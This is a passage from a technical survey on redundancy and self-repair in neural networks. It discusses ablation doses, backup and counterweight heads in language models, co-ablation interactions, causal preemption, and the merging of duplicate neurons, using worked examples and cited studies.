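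Given this variety, Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single mechanistic explanation. They thought some of it might be an uninteresting consequence of putting a model into a state it never reaches on real inputs. But they also considered a form of genuine takeover, in which several heads can do a task and the first to do it leaves a signal that the task is done. If that head is removed, the signal is missing and a later head does the task.

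The backup name movers fit this description. They move names in some other texts, and they start doing so in the original task when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This is better evidence for a shared job than the change after ablation, because it shows the backups can do the name movers' work when given the same input. However, other components did not appear to make up for the loss of heads that attend to the previous token or that continue a sequence seen earlier in the text.

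### Takeover and release

Backups and erasing neurons can preserve the loss equally well, but they have different implications for redundancy. Take two small networks whose correct output is $s$. In the first,

$$y = A + B, \qquad A = s, \quad B = s - A$$

so $B$ supplies whatever $A$ has failed to supply. In the second,

$$y = s + A + C, \qquad A = t, \quad C = -A$$

where $t$ has nothing to do with $s$. Here $A$ writes something the output doesn't need, and $C$ erases it.

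| Network | $A$ delivers | The other component delivers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, intact | $s$ | 0 | $s$ |
| First, $A$ removed | 0 | $s$ | $s$ |
| Second, intact | $t$ | $-t$ | $s$ |
| Second, $A$ removed | 0 | 0 | $s$ |

Removing $A$ leaves the loss unchanged in both networks, and in both the other component's contribution rises by exactly the amount that $A$ delivered. In the first network, $B$ ends up producing what $A$ produced. In the second, $C$ had been cancelling $A$'s contribution, and it produces nothing once $A$ is gone. The four-step inference therefore fails for the second network, even though another component visibly responds. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring the responding component's contribution after the removal, as well as how much it changed.

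The formula for a shared job, as first stated, uses the values that components normally deliver, and $B$ normally delivers 0. $B$ passes only if the formula instead uses the value it delivers once $A$ is gone. A dormant backup like $B$ can do another component's job, but it doesn't do that job in the intact network. An engineer worried about failures may count that as redundancy, while a researcher describing how the intact network computes its answer may not.

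### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair is release. Earlier experiments only compared a component present with the same component deleted. In that comparison, a backup that switches on when a signal disappears can look just like a component that always responds in proportion to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal by degrees.

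The researchers asked four models, one each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the attribute it asserted. They measured the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus that of the words for the wrong one. In each model, they found one or two neurons, called the core, that accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's ability to separate true from false.

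Next they put every possible replacement value for a core neuron on one scale. Let $m$ be the midpoint between the neuron's activations on a statement and on its partner, and let $\Delta$ be the partner's activation minus the statement's own. Setting the neuron to the value $v$ gives it the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, and averages 4.5 over the whole dataset. On the true statement, a dose of 1 leaves the activation at 6, and a dose of −1 changes it to the partner's value, 2. At a dose of 0, the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements.

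| Value given to the neuron | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Its own (6 or 2) | 1 | 1 |
| The midpoint, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The partner's (2 or 6) | −1 | −1 |
| The dataset average, 4.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Zero | −2 | 2 |

In this case, only replacing the activation with the midpoint removes the signal exactly. Zero ablation reverses the signal on the true statement and doubles it on the false one. Ablating with zeros, averages or resampled values therefore disturbs each pair of statements by a different amount, and the disturbance is largest where the two activations are close together. Li and Janson's warning that replacement values can mislead later layers thus also applies to measurements of self-repair.

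Ahmad and colleagues held the core at a given dose and measured the contribution of one later component at a time. They replaced the component's activation with its activation on the partner statement, with the core at the same dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive contribution supports the right verdict and a negative one opposes it. The components were single neurons and similar small units, which the researchers call directions because each adds varying amounts of a fixed pattern of numbers to the residual stream.

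The contributions followed, approximately, a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is the contribution of direction $r$. The constant $\text{own}_r$ is the direction's contribution at dose 0, when the core carries no signal, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the direction responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction a relay if the slope is positive and a counterweight if it is negative. Of the 81 downstream directions they examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights.

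They fitted each line at doses 1, 0 and −1 and tested it at ½ and −½. The median error was 9% of a direction's full range of response. The response of a backup that switched on only when the signal was lost would have stayed flat and then risen. They could also partly predict the size of a slope from the weights by comparing what the core writes with what the direction reads. The rank correlation of this comparison with the measured slopes ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across models, which suggests that the response reflects a connection present before any ablation.

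As the dose fell, one counterweight in the Gemma model went from opposing the right verdict by 2.1 to supporting it by 3.9. This doesn't necessarily mean it took over the core's role, because a negative dose makes the core push towards the wrong verdict. A component that opposes the core then supports the right one.

In GPT-2 small, the intervention could reach ten heads of the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. Seven of them followed the law, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backup behaviour reported in that circuit is the release of a connection already active in the intact model.

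The straight lines are good evidence against a switch, but a negative slope does not rule out a takeover. Apply doses to $A$ in the two small networks, so that it delivers $\lambda s$ in the first and $\lambda t$ in the second. The responders then deliver

$$B = s - \lambda s, \qquad C = 0 - \lambda t$$

For positive $s$ and $t$, both are straight lines with negative slopes, so both components are counterweights by the sign of the slope. They differ in the constant, since at dose 0 $B$ contributes all of $s$ and $C$ contributes nothing. Ahmad and colleagues report that some of their directions contributed almost nothing in the intact model. Any of these with a negative slope must have a positive constant, so it supports the right verdict at dose 0, as a backup would. The backup name movers that copied the right name after the removal probably belong in this class, although Wang and colleagues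 measured direct effects on the logits and Ahmad and colleagues measured total effects.

The law also has a narrow scope. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because they promote or suppress words connected with truth and falsity, and they note that the ratio of counterweights to relays is specific to that selection. They studied one kind of judgement, read at a single token. The response is linear only between doses 1 and −1 and levels off outside that range, where a zero ablation can easily land. The test doses lay between the fitted ones, so they confirm that the response is smooth but don't rule out other smooth curves.

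Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than the roughly 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported. Both results may be right, because moving a neuron to its partner's value may not shrink the residual stream, while removing a whole head usually does.

### How much of the repair is release

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports the most direct attempt to divide self-repair into its sources. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, returned to the task with the two names and split the heads into groups. Retrieval heads attend to the right name and raise its logit, as name movers do. Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of a name that the model is already about to predict, as negative name movers do. After zeroing some of the retrieval heads, they accounted for the result with

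$$H = D - R - B - N$$

where $D$ is the direct contribution removed and $H$ is the fall in the margin. The difference between them is the repair. $R$ is the part that comes from weaker copy suppression, $B$ is the net change in all the other heads and neuron blocks, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalization.

In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, zeroing the ten strongest retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and other components for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization. With twenty or more heads zeroed, the other components supplied at least twice as much repair as the copy-suppression heads.

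This counts against the view that copy-suppression heads explain most self-repair, but it doesn't show that takeover explains the rest. Gupta and colleagues call $B$ the backup response, but it is a remainder that would include the effect of the erasing neurons Rushing and Nanda found. If those neurons erased less, $B$ would rise just as it would if a backup had taken over.

The balance also changes with the size of the model. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, trained on the same data in the same order, after removing 0.5 logits of direct contribution from each. The figures for the smallest and the largest, in logits, are approximately as follows:

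| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Restored by weaker copy suppression | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Restored by other components and normalization | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Remaining fall in the margin | −0.05 | 0.38 |

The smallest model did slightly better after losing its retrieval heads. About two thirds of the compensation came from heads that stopped opposing the answer, so duplication of the retrieval heads by other heads does not explain most of the model's steady margin.

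Gupta and colleagues offer a hypothesis about the difference. In the four smaller models, the margin computed from the intermediate layers rises above its final value and then falls, so these models may depend on suppression in later layers to correct the excess. In the two largest models, the margin is highest at the output. The hypothesis is that these models suppress less when intact, so removing a component releases less suppression. Suppression and excess broadly rose and fell together during training, which is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't establish it.

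A repeat of the experiment, with about 0.8 logits removed, tested whether the responding heads mattered by holding selected heads at their normal outputs. In Pythia-410M, the margin rose by 0.07 when all heads were free to respond. It fell by 0.08 when the backup heads were held fixed, and by 0.73 when the copy-suppression heads were held fixed too. The margin therefore stayed up because these heads responded to the removal.

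In Pythia-12B, holding the backup heads fixed deepened the fall from 0.58 to 0.88, although the heads outside the removed and copy-suppression groups had together restored only 0.07. This may be because some heads counteracted the repair. Gupta and colleagues needed 34 heads to cover 90% of the positive response in this model, but only one in Pythia-1B. Any takeover in the larger model looks more like the earlier example of five small components compensating for a large one than like a spare copy.

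Repair also occurred in the OPT models and in Llama 3.1 8B. Reducing the precision of the retrieval heads' weights, a common way to save memory, gave a similar pattern without any deletion. In Pythia, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, and it also rose overall with size in OPT. All these measurements use sentences built from templates for one task, so they don't show how much of the damage would reach the output for other abilities.

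### Lost content or mere disturbance

Replacing a component's output removes what the component computed and also disturbs the residual stream. Ablation studies usually attribute the resulting damage to the lost computation, but the network may be sensitive to any disturbance of that size at that place. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) separates the two effects in MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba blocks. Mamba blocks process the parts of an image in sequence and carry information forward.

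Kousar and Zia replaced a block's output with its average and recorded the numbers that this change added to the residual stream. As a control, they added the same numbers in shuffled order, so that the disturbance had the same size and entered at the same place but was unrelated to what the block had computed.

On 50,000 test images, removing one of the 12 blocks in the smallest version of the model lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled disturbance, which served as a control, lowered it by almost the same amount, with an average difference of 0.016 points and a 90% interval that included zero. The control can detect lost content where there is some, because in DeiT-Small and Swin-T, two classifiers that use only attention, real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 and 1.0 points more than the shuffled version.

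The contrast arises partly because ablating the MambaVision blocks does little damage. Relative to the damage, the effect of lost content was similar in MambaVision and Swin-T, and much larger in DeiT-Small. The shuffled control can also be too harsh, because it may put large values where the network normally has small ones. In one layer of DeiT-Small, it caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. For MambaVision, Kousar and Zia got the same average result with a second control that kept every magnitude in place but flipped some signs.

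Such a result could mean that the network hardly uses what any one block computes, or that it does use it and the other blocks compensate when that block is removed. The results of removing whole groups of blocks favour the second explanation. Removing all six attention blocks lowered the model's accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from removing them one at a time. Shuffled disturbances of the same size, arranged to reinforce one another as the real ones do, lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. Removing all six Mamba blocks lowered it by 3.9 points, and the corresponding shuffled disturbances lowered it by 1.8.

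The blocks' content therefore matters a good deal in combination, although losing any one block does little harm. But the experiment doesn't show that the surviving blocks change what they do. They may already carry more signal than the output needs, like the components whose total stayed above the cap after one was removed. The experiment also doesn't show that attention blocks matter more because they use attention. In MambaVision they always come after the Mamba blocks in the same stage, and the network was also more sensitive to shuffled disturbances at those later positions.

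## Removing components together

Removing one component may cause no loss because another covers for it. An experimenter who suspects this can remove both and measure the damage. The same difficulty arises in the theory of causation, where the usual test for a cause fails whenever a second cause would produce the same effect.

### Causes that seem to make no difference

Under the but-for test, the usual test for causation, something is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, trace the idea to David Hume and credit its main modern version to David Lewis. The test fails in two kinds of case. In overdetermination, several sufficient causes operate at once, as when two bullets hit a victim together and either would have killed. Neither bullet passes the test, because the victim would have died without it. In preemption,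 one cause produces the effect before another can. Halpern and Pearl describe a fire that burns down a house shortly before a second fire would have done so. The first fire fails the test even though it destroyed the house.

Ablating a single component is a but-for test. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that interpretability research has adopted this test along with its weakness, and so systematically misses causes that work in parallel. The network with a capped total described earlier is a case of overdetermination, and a dormant backup is a case of preemption.

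Halpern and Pearl repair the test by asking whether the effect depends on A under some contingency. If fire B had never started, whether the house burned would have depended on fire A, so fire A counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, fire B would also count as a cause. They therefore allow only contingencies that don't interfere with the process that actually occurred.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses a later version by Halpern, which allows the investigator to hold other variables only at their actual values. Fire B never reached the house. If that is held fixed and fire A is absent, the house stands, so A was a cause. But in the case of the two bullets, the second bullet still kills when it is held at its actual value, so the outcome changes only when both are absent.

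In ablation experiments, the counterpart of the bullets case is to remove both components. The counterpart of the fires case is to remove one component and freeze the other at its output in the intact network. With the dormant backup $B = s - A$, which normally outputs 0, freezing $B$ and removing $A$ lowers the total output from $s$ to 0. Removal with freezing also does damage when the other component is a counterweight. If $C = -A$ normally cancels a signal $t$ from $A$, freezing $C$ at $-t$ and removing $A$ changes the total output from $s$ to $s - t$. Damage under freezing therefore shows that the other component's response had kept the output steady, but not whether the response was a takeover or a release.

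Philosophers still disagree about the definitions. Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that the two main theories in Halpern and Pearl's tradition violate a constraint that any sound theory should meet. Halpern and Pearl hold that a causal verdict depends on the model, including the choice of variables. A neural network's equations are known, as Mueller notes, but the experimenter still decides whether the variables are neurons, heads or layers.

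### The sign of an interaction

Let $\Delta$ stand for the damage from an ablation, either a fall in the output or a rise in the loss. The interaction between $A$ and $B$ is the damage from removing both minus the sum of the separate damages:

$$I(A,B) = \Delta(A,B) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B)$$

The same number can be written as $[\Delta(A,B) - \Delta(A)] - \Delta(B)$, which is how much more damage removing $B$ does after $A$ has been removed than when $A$ is still present.

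In the networks below, the correct output is 1, $A = 1$, and ablation sets a component to zero. In the first three, $B = 1$. The last two are the backup and the counterweight, which respond to $A$.

| Network | Intact output | Without $A$ | Without the other | Without both | Interaction, output | Interaction, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, A + B)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
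| $A \times B$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| $\tfrac{1}{2}A + \tfrac{1}{2}B$ | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | +½ |
| $A + B$, with $B = 1 - A$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| $1 + A + C$, with $C = -A$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | +1 | −1 |

In the capped sum, either component is enough, so damage appears only when both are removed. In the product, removing one component already reduces the output to zero, so removing the other does no further damage, which makes the interaction negative.

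The half-copies do the same job, yet their interaction in the output is zero, so two exact duplicates can look like two unrelated components whose effects add up. Measured by squared error, the same pair has an interaction of +½, which comes from the squaring. If removing two components takes $a$ and $b$ from a sum, the squared error is $a^2$ or $b^2$ when one is removed and $(a+b)^2$ when both are, so the interaction is $2ab$. For the half-copies that is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2}$. In a network that adds the price of a book, 10, to the postage, 3, the components that supply the two amounts would have an interaction of 60 by the same measure, although they do quite different jobs.

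The backup and the counterweight have the same interaction in the output. In language models, researchers often measure damage as a fall in the margin between two answers, and a positive interaction on that scale may come from a counterweight rather than a backup. The joint damage distinguishes the two cases here, because removing the backup pair reduces the output to 0 and removing the counterweight pair leaves it at 1.

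### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues measured the damage from removing components together in the GPT-2 small circuit that completes sentences containing two names. They zeroed the name movers, which copy the right name, and the documented backups, first in separate groups and then all together. With nothing zeroed, the model's margin for the right name was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate falls in the margin | Fall when removed together |
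|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, while the damage from removing a random set of the same size is approximately additive. The excess comes only from the interaction between the two groups. Removing both groups does 1.30 of damage, compared with 0.28 and 0.30 for removing each alone, which gives an interaction of 0.72. Within each group, the joint damage is slightly less than the sum, even though the three name movers all copy the same name to the same place. A search for positive interactions among the name movers alone would therefore have missed their shared function. About half of the margin remains after all eleven heads are removed, so other parts of the model also contribute to the answer.

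Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set $S$ of components that the researcher already considers important. It then ranks every other component $u$ by how much the effect of removing it grows once $S$ is gone:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\text{removing } u \text{ after } S) - \mathcal{E}(\text{removing } u \text{ alone})$$

An ablation changes the logit of every possible next token. $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of those changes, weighted by the probability that the intact model gave each token and averaged over the prompts. If every logit rises by the same amount, the predicted probabilities stay the same and $\mathcal{E}$ is 0. $\mathcal{E}$ can be computed without knowing the correct tokens, but it doesn't measure whether a component made the correct token more or less likely.

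Gong and colleagues prove two results about this comparison. One is that a dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant unit as long as the model is intact. Their example has a signal $q$ that is 1 while $S$ works and 0 afterwards, and an output of

$$q + (1 - q)\,b$$

where $b = 1$ is the backup's activation. A further unit $n$ also has activation 1, but nothing reads it. While $q$ is 1, removing either unit changes nothing, and small changes to either have no effect. Once $q$ is 0, removing $b$ lowers the output from 1 to 0, and removing $n$ still does nothing.

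The other result concerns sets with more than one member. The change in the effect of removing $u$ equals the sum of all interactions between $u$ and the members of $S$, including those that involve several members at once. For a set of two components, $s_1$ and $s_2$, this is

$$I(u, s_1) + I(u, s_2) + I(u, s_1, s_2)$$

where the last term is whatever the pairs can't account for. The method measures the total without measuring the terms. Terms of opposite sign can cancel, so a change of zero doesn't show that every interaction is zero.

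To test the ranking, they removed the three name movers and checked where the eight documented backups fell among the remaining 141 heads. They scored it by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, while the best standard importance score computed on the intact model reached 0.665. Measuring effects only after the removal, without subtracting the effects in the intact model, gave 0.758. Only four of the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest were documented backups.

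Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups became important merely because the ablation disturbed the model. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage and change to the output. Removing these sets gave an average ROC-AUC of only 0.40 on new prompts, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on the size of the disturbance. Normalization doesn't explain the ranking either, since the ROC-AUC rose to 0.983 when they held the scaling at its values in the intact model.

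These results are strong evidence that the two groups are dependent, but weaker evidence that only removal can reveal the dependence. The theorem covers information about one unit at a time, but heads can also be compared with one another in the intact model. Ranking heads by how closely their activity followed that of the name movers scored 0.93. Ranking them by attention to the right name scored 0.96, though this relied on knowing what name movers do. The benchmark labels also came from an experiment that removed the same three heads. To address this, Gong and colleagues used attention, copying and direct contributions in the intact model to choose a second list of five dormant heads. On this list, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 and joint activity 0.955.

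To test for preemption, they also froze heads at their intact outputs after removing the name movers. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57, and freezing the top eight heads by conditional co-ablation lowered it by 0.90. Freezing eight heads chosen by a standard gradient-based score lowered it by 1.36, although none of them was a documented backup. Since freezing counterweights also lowers the margin, the size of the loss is a poor guide to which heads have taken over.

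In other circuits, a head's score was a weaker predictor of the damage from freezing it. Across twelve tests covering four kinds of heads in GPT-2 small, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.12.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of connection, OR, AND and ADDER gates, which correspond to the examples with a cap, a product and a plain sum. In an OR gate, either sending component is enough to activate the receiver. In an AND gate, the receiver needs both. In an ADDER gate, the contributions add up.

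Researchers look for the components and connections of a circuit in two ways. Noising runs the model on the original input and replaces some activations with those from a corrupted input, such as a sentence with different names. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted input and restores some of the original activations. If an original activation counts as 1 and a corrupted one as 0, a gate with two inputs behaves as follows:

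| Gate | Fall after corrupting one | Fall after corrupting both | Interaction when corrupting | Rise after restoring one | Rise after restoring both | Interaction when restoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Single ablations miss an OR gate because corrupting one input at a time (noising) has no effect on it. Restoring one input at a time (denoising) reveals it. Chen, Yang and colleagues combine the two procedures to identify gates without testing every combination. A connection that matters only under noising belongs to an AND gate, one that matters only under denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one that matters under both belongs to an ADDER gate.

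The gates also explain why a search may find a different circuit when it tests connections in a different order. A common procedure tests connections in turn and discards any whose removal does no harm. At an OR gate, it discards the first path it tests. The other path is then necessary and stays in the circuit.

Chen, Yang and colleagues report that OR gates in language models typically join backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often join different functions that are all necessary. This supports reading a positive interaction under ablation as a sign of redundancy. But half-copies form an ADDER gate, so the classification groups exact duplicates with components whose effects simply add. The method can also mistake an ADDER gate for an AND or OR gate if noising and denoising use different thresholds for what counts as an effect.

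### Opposite readings of the same sign

The sign of an interaction reverses when the experimenter restores components instead of removing them. Removing two redundant components does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. But restoring both improves performance by less than the sum of the improvements from restoring each alone, because the second adds little once the first is in place.

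Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, removed components but took a smaller joint effect as the mark of redundancy. The study concerns Geneformer, a transformer trained on records of gene activity in about 100 million cells. Its components were features, directions in the activations that a separate network had extracted. Kendiukhov set features to zero and measured the shift $d$ in features of a later layer. For three features the redundancy ratio was

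$$R = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the combined effect is as large as the separate effects added together. The median ratio was 0.74 for pairs in earlier work, and the average was 0.59 for seven triplets whose features came from the same biological pathway. Of 5,000 later effects, 94.1% were smaller than the sum of the separate effects and 0.14% were larger. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy increases as more features are removed.

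A chain of necessary steps would give the same pattern. Each triplet took its features from layers 0, 5 and 11, so an earlier feature may have been an input to a later one. In the extreme case, where each feature depends entirely on the one before, removing one does as much damage as removing several. The ratio is then 1/2 for pairs and 1/3 for triplets, even though no feature duplicates another.

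The absolute values in the formula can also lower the ratio without any interaction. If one removal shifts a later feature by +1, another shifts it by −0.5, and the effects add up, the joint shift is 0.5. The sizes of the separate shifts total 1.5, so the ratio is 1/3. Kendiukhov's one triplet that combined two different pathways had a ratio of 0.56, slightly lower than the average for features from the same pathway. If the ratio measured shared content, one would expect it to be higher for unrelated features, though a single triplet is weak evidence. The study shows that the effects combine less than additively, but not which of these explanations is responsible.

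### Synthetic lethality and the nervous system of a worm

Geneticists have long deleted genes in pairs. *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* (Towlson and Barabási, 2019) describes synthetic lethality, in which an organism survives the loss of either gene but dies if it loses both. Geneticists call an interaction negative when deleting both genes does more harm than expected, so they class synthetic lethality as negative, although the formula above gives it a positive sign.

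Towlson and Barabási apply the idea to the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. In earlier laboratory work, destroying the AVA and AVD classes of neurons together left the worm unable to move backwards, but destroying either class alone did not. In another case, destroying four classes of sensory neurons sent larvae into a dormant, resistant form whatever their surroundings, but destroying fewer of the four did not have the same effect.

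Towlson and Barabási used the worm's wiring diagram to calculate how many muscle cells its touch neurons could control independently, which was 89 in the intact network. They then removed each possible pair of the diagram's 279 neurons in turn. Of the 38,781 pairs, only 57 reduced the number of controllable muscle cells when neither neuron did so alone. Of the 3,580,779 triplets, 46 caused a loss of control that none of their individual neurons or pairs had caused.

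In 16 of the 57 pairs, the two neurons sit at different stages of the pathway. In the simplest case, two upstream neurons supply three motor neurons, which connect to two muscles. Controlling the two muscles independently requires two independent signals. Two signals still get through when one motor neuron is removed, but only one gets through when an upstream neuron is removed as well. The upstream neuron supplies signals and the motor neuron passes them on, so they have different jobs, yet losing one makes the other indispensable. These pairs are predictions from a wiring diagram, but they are enough to show that a positive interaction doesn't require duplication.

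Bacik, Schaub and colleagues (2016), in *Flow-based network analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*, had already removed the same 38,781 pairs in a simulation. They measured how much each removal changed the groups of neurons within which signals tend to circulate. They called a pair synergistic if removing both neurons together had a far larger effect than removing them separately. Kendiukhov also uses "synergy" for a joint effect above the sum, while Gong and colleagues treat such an excess as a sign of hidden redundancy. Because the labels conflict, comparing these studies has to start from the measured effects.

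### The number of combinations

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triplets. Testing only pairs can miss redundancy. In the earlier network where five small components compensate for a large one, every pairwise interaction is zero because removing any two components does no damage.

Conditional co-ablation needs much less computation because the researcher supplies the set $S$. For the three name movers, it takes 283 evaluations over the prompts, plus one for the intact model. Without a known set, a researcher would have to repeat the steps that follow the removal for every candidate set. In GPT-2 small, these steps take about 3 seconds on one GPU with 48 prompts, so testing all triplets of heads would take more than two weeks. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and about 178 million triplets, which would take roughly a thousand years at about 3 minutes each.

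An alternative is to remove many components at once and see what still works. Researchers do this when they reduce a network to a small set of components that is supposed to explain a behaviour. But the effects of the removed components can cancel. Suppose a network computes $s + A + C$, where $A$ always contributes 1 and $C$ independently contributes −1. Removing either alone produces an error of 1, but removing both leaves the output at $s$. A search over which components to remove can find many such combinations, and the small set that remains will give the right answers without explaining how the full network reaches them.

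One proposed remedy is to fix the set of components to keep and remove random subsets of the rest. With $A$ and $C$, two of the four possible subsets contain exactly one of the components, and removing either of these subsets exposes the cancellation. In a large network, random choices may miss a rare harmful subset, so a stricter version uses an adversary, a second optimization that searches for the subset whose removal raises the loss most. The adversary could exploit random noise on particular inputs, so it needs restrictions, such as having to choose a single subset for a whole batch of inputs.

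If the kept set survives this search, the discarded components can probably be removed in any combination without loss on those inputs. This is a much stronger result than a single harmless ablation, but it still concerns only whether components can be removed.

### Dependence without a shared job

A positive interaction shows that the damage from losing one component depends on whether the other is present. The two components may still respond to different things. Suppose a smoke detector and a heat detector ring the same alarm. In a fire that produces both smoke and heat, the alarm still rings if one detector is disconnected, but not if both are. The interaction is +1, as in the capped sum. In a smouldering fire that produces little heat, only the smoke detector rings the alarm.

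The ablations used to compute an interaction provide more information than the interaction itself. In a network whose components don't respond to each other's removal, the output after removing either $A$ or $B$ is what the other achieves alone. The definition of a shared job compares these two outputs, and the joint ablation, which silences both components, supplies the third. The outputs have to be compared input by input. If losing $A$ causes errors on one half of a dataset and losing $B$ causes equally large errors on the other half, the average losses are the same even though the components do different work.

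## Testing whether one component can replace another

Two components can depend on each other without doing the same thing, so a joint ablation does not show whether one could replace the other. A substitution test examines this more directly by removing one component and measuring how much of the damage the other can undo. The simplest case is a pair of neurons that are exact copies, because a theorem establishes when a network can do without a unit in that case.

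### Merging exact duplicates

Suppose two neurons in a layer have the same incoming weights and the same bias, the constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum. Their activations are then equal on every input, and an engineer can merge them by adding their outgoing weights. With tanh, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between −1 and 1,

$$3\tanh(2x+1) + 2\tanh(2x+1) = 5\tanh(2x+1)$$

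At $x = 0$ the two neurons contribute 2.285 and 1.523, and one neuron with an outgoing weight of 5 contributes their sum, 3.808. Since $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, the engineer can also merge two neurons whose incoming weights and biases differ only in sign by subtracting one outgoing weight from the other.

In 1992 the mathematician Sussmann proved that tanh networks with one hidden layer (a single layer of neurons between input and output) offer hardly any other way to save a unit. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, states the theorem for networks of the form

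$$f(x) = d + \sum_i a_i \tanh(b_i x + c_i)$$

Fewer hidden units could compute the same function if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- some unit is idle, because its outgoing weight $a_i$ is 0;
- some unit is constant, because its incoming weight $b_i$ is 0;
- two units have the same $b$ and $c$, or the same with both signs reversed.

An engineer can delete an idle unit outright, add a constant unit's contribution to $d$, and merge a matching pair.

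In *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any number of inputs and outputs, a smaller network can compute the same function as a larger one only if the larger one contains an idle unit, a constant unit or a matching pair, meaning two units whose tanh functions are equal up to sign. If the two networks compute the same function, subtracting one from the other leaves a weighted sum of tanh functions and a constant that equals 0 on every input. Tanh functions that are neither constant nor equal up to sign can't cancel in this way unless every weight in the sum is 0.

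The best argument for the view that removability shows a shared job is that if no unit is idle or constant and the network could still manage with one unit fewer, two of its units must be copies. But this conclusion depends on several assumptions, and an ordinary ablation violates the most important one.

The theorem lets the engineer readjust the remaining units after removing one, while an ablation leaves them unchanged. In a network with one hidden layer, the output is a sum of the units' contributions, so zeroing a unit changes the output by that unit's contribution. If zeroing it leaves the output the same on every input, the unit did nothing. If mean ablation leaves the output the same on every input, the unit either did nothing or was constant. Ablating a copy with a nonzero outgoing weight changes the output under both methods. The theorem therefore supports inferring that a unit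 is a copy only when the remaining units are readjusted after the removal.

The two functions must also agree exactly on infinitely many inputs, not just on a list of examples. Bioli and colleagues point out that agreement on any open region of inputs is enough, however small the region, because the values of tanh there determine its values everywhere.

Matching units also don't quite meet the definition of a shared job, because they can carry the same signal at different strengths. In the example, one neuron alone produces $3\tanh(2x+1)$ and the other $2\tanh(2x+1)$. The weight-balanced copies of Casper and colleagues differed in the same way.

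Exact copies are probably uncommon in practice. Farrugia-Roberts notes that weights drawn at random almost never satisfy any of the three conditions, but training doesn't choose weights at random and may favour weights that do. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, trained networks with one to five hidden neurons and no biases. Between 10% and 30% of the runs, depending on network size, ended with at least two neurons whose incoming weights were equal. When they added biases, almost all such solutions disappeared.

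### Spare units without a copy in ReLU networks

Many networks use ReLU, the function that turns negative values into zero. Merging works there too, and the incoming weights and biases need only be proportional, because $\text{ReLU}(2z) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(z)$. Reversing the signs has a different effect, however:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(-z) = z$$

Applying this identity to $z = x$ and to $z = x - 1$, and subtracting, gives

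$$\text{ReLU}(x) = 1 + \text{ReLU}(-x) + \text{ReLU}(x-1) - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$$

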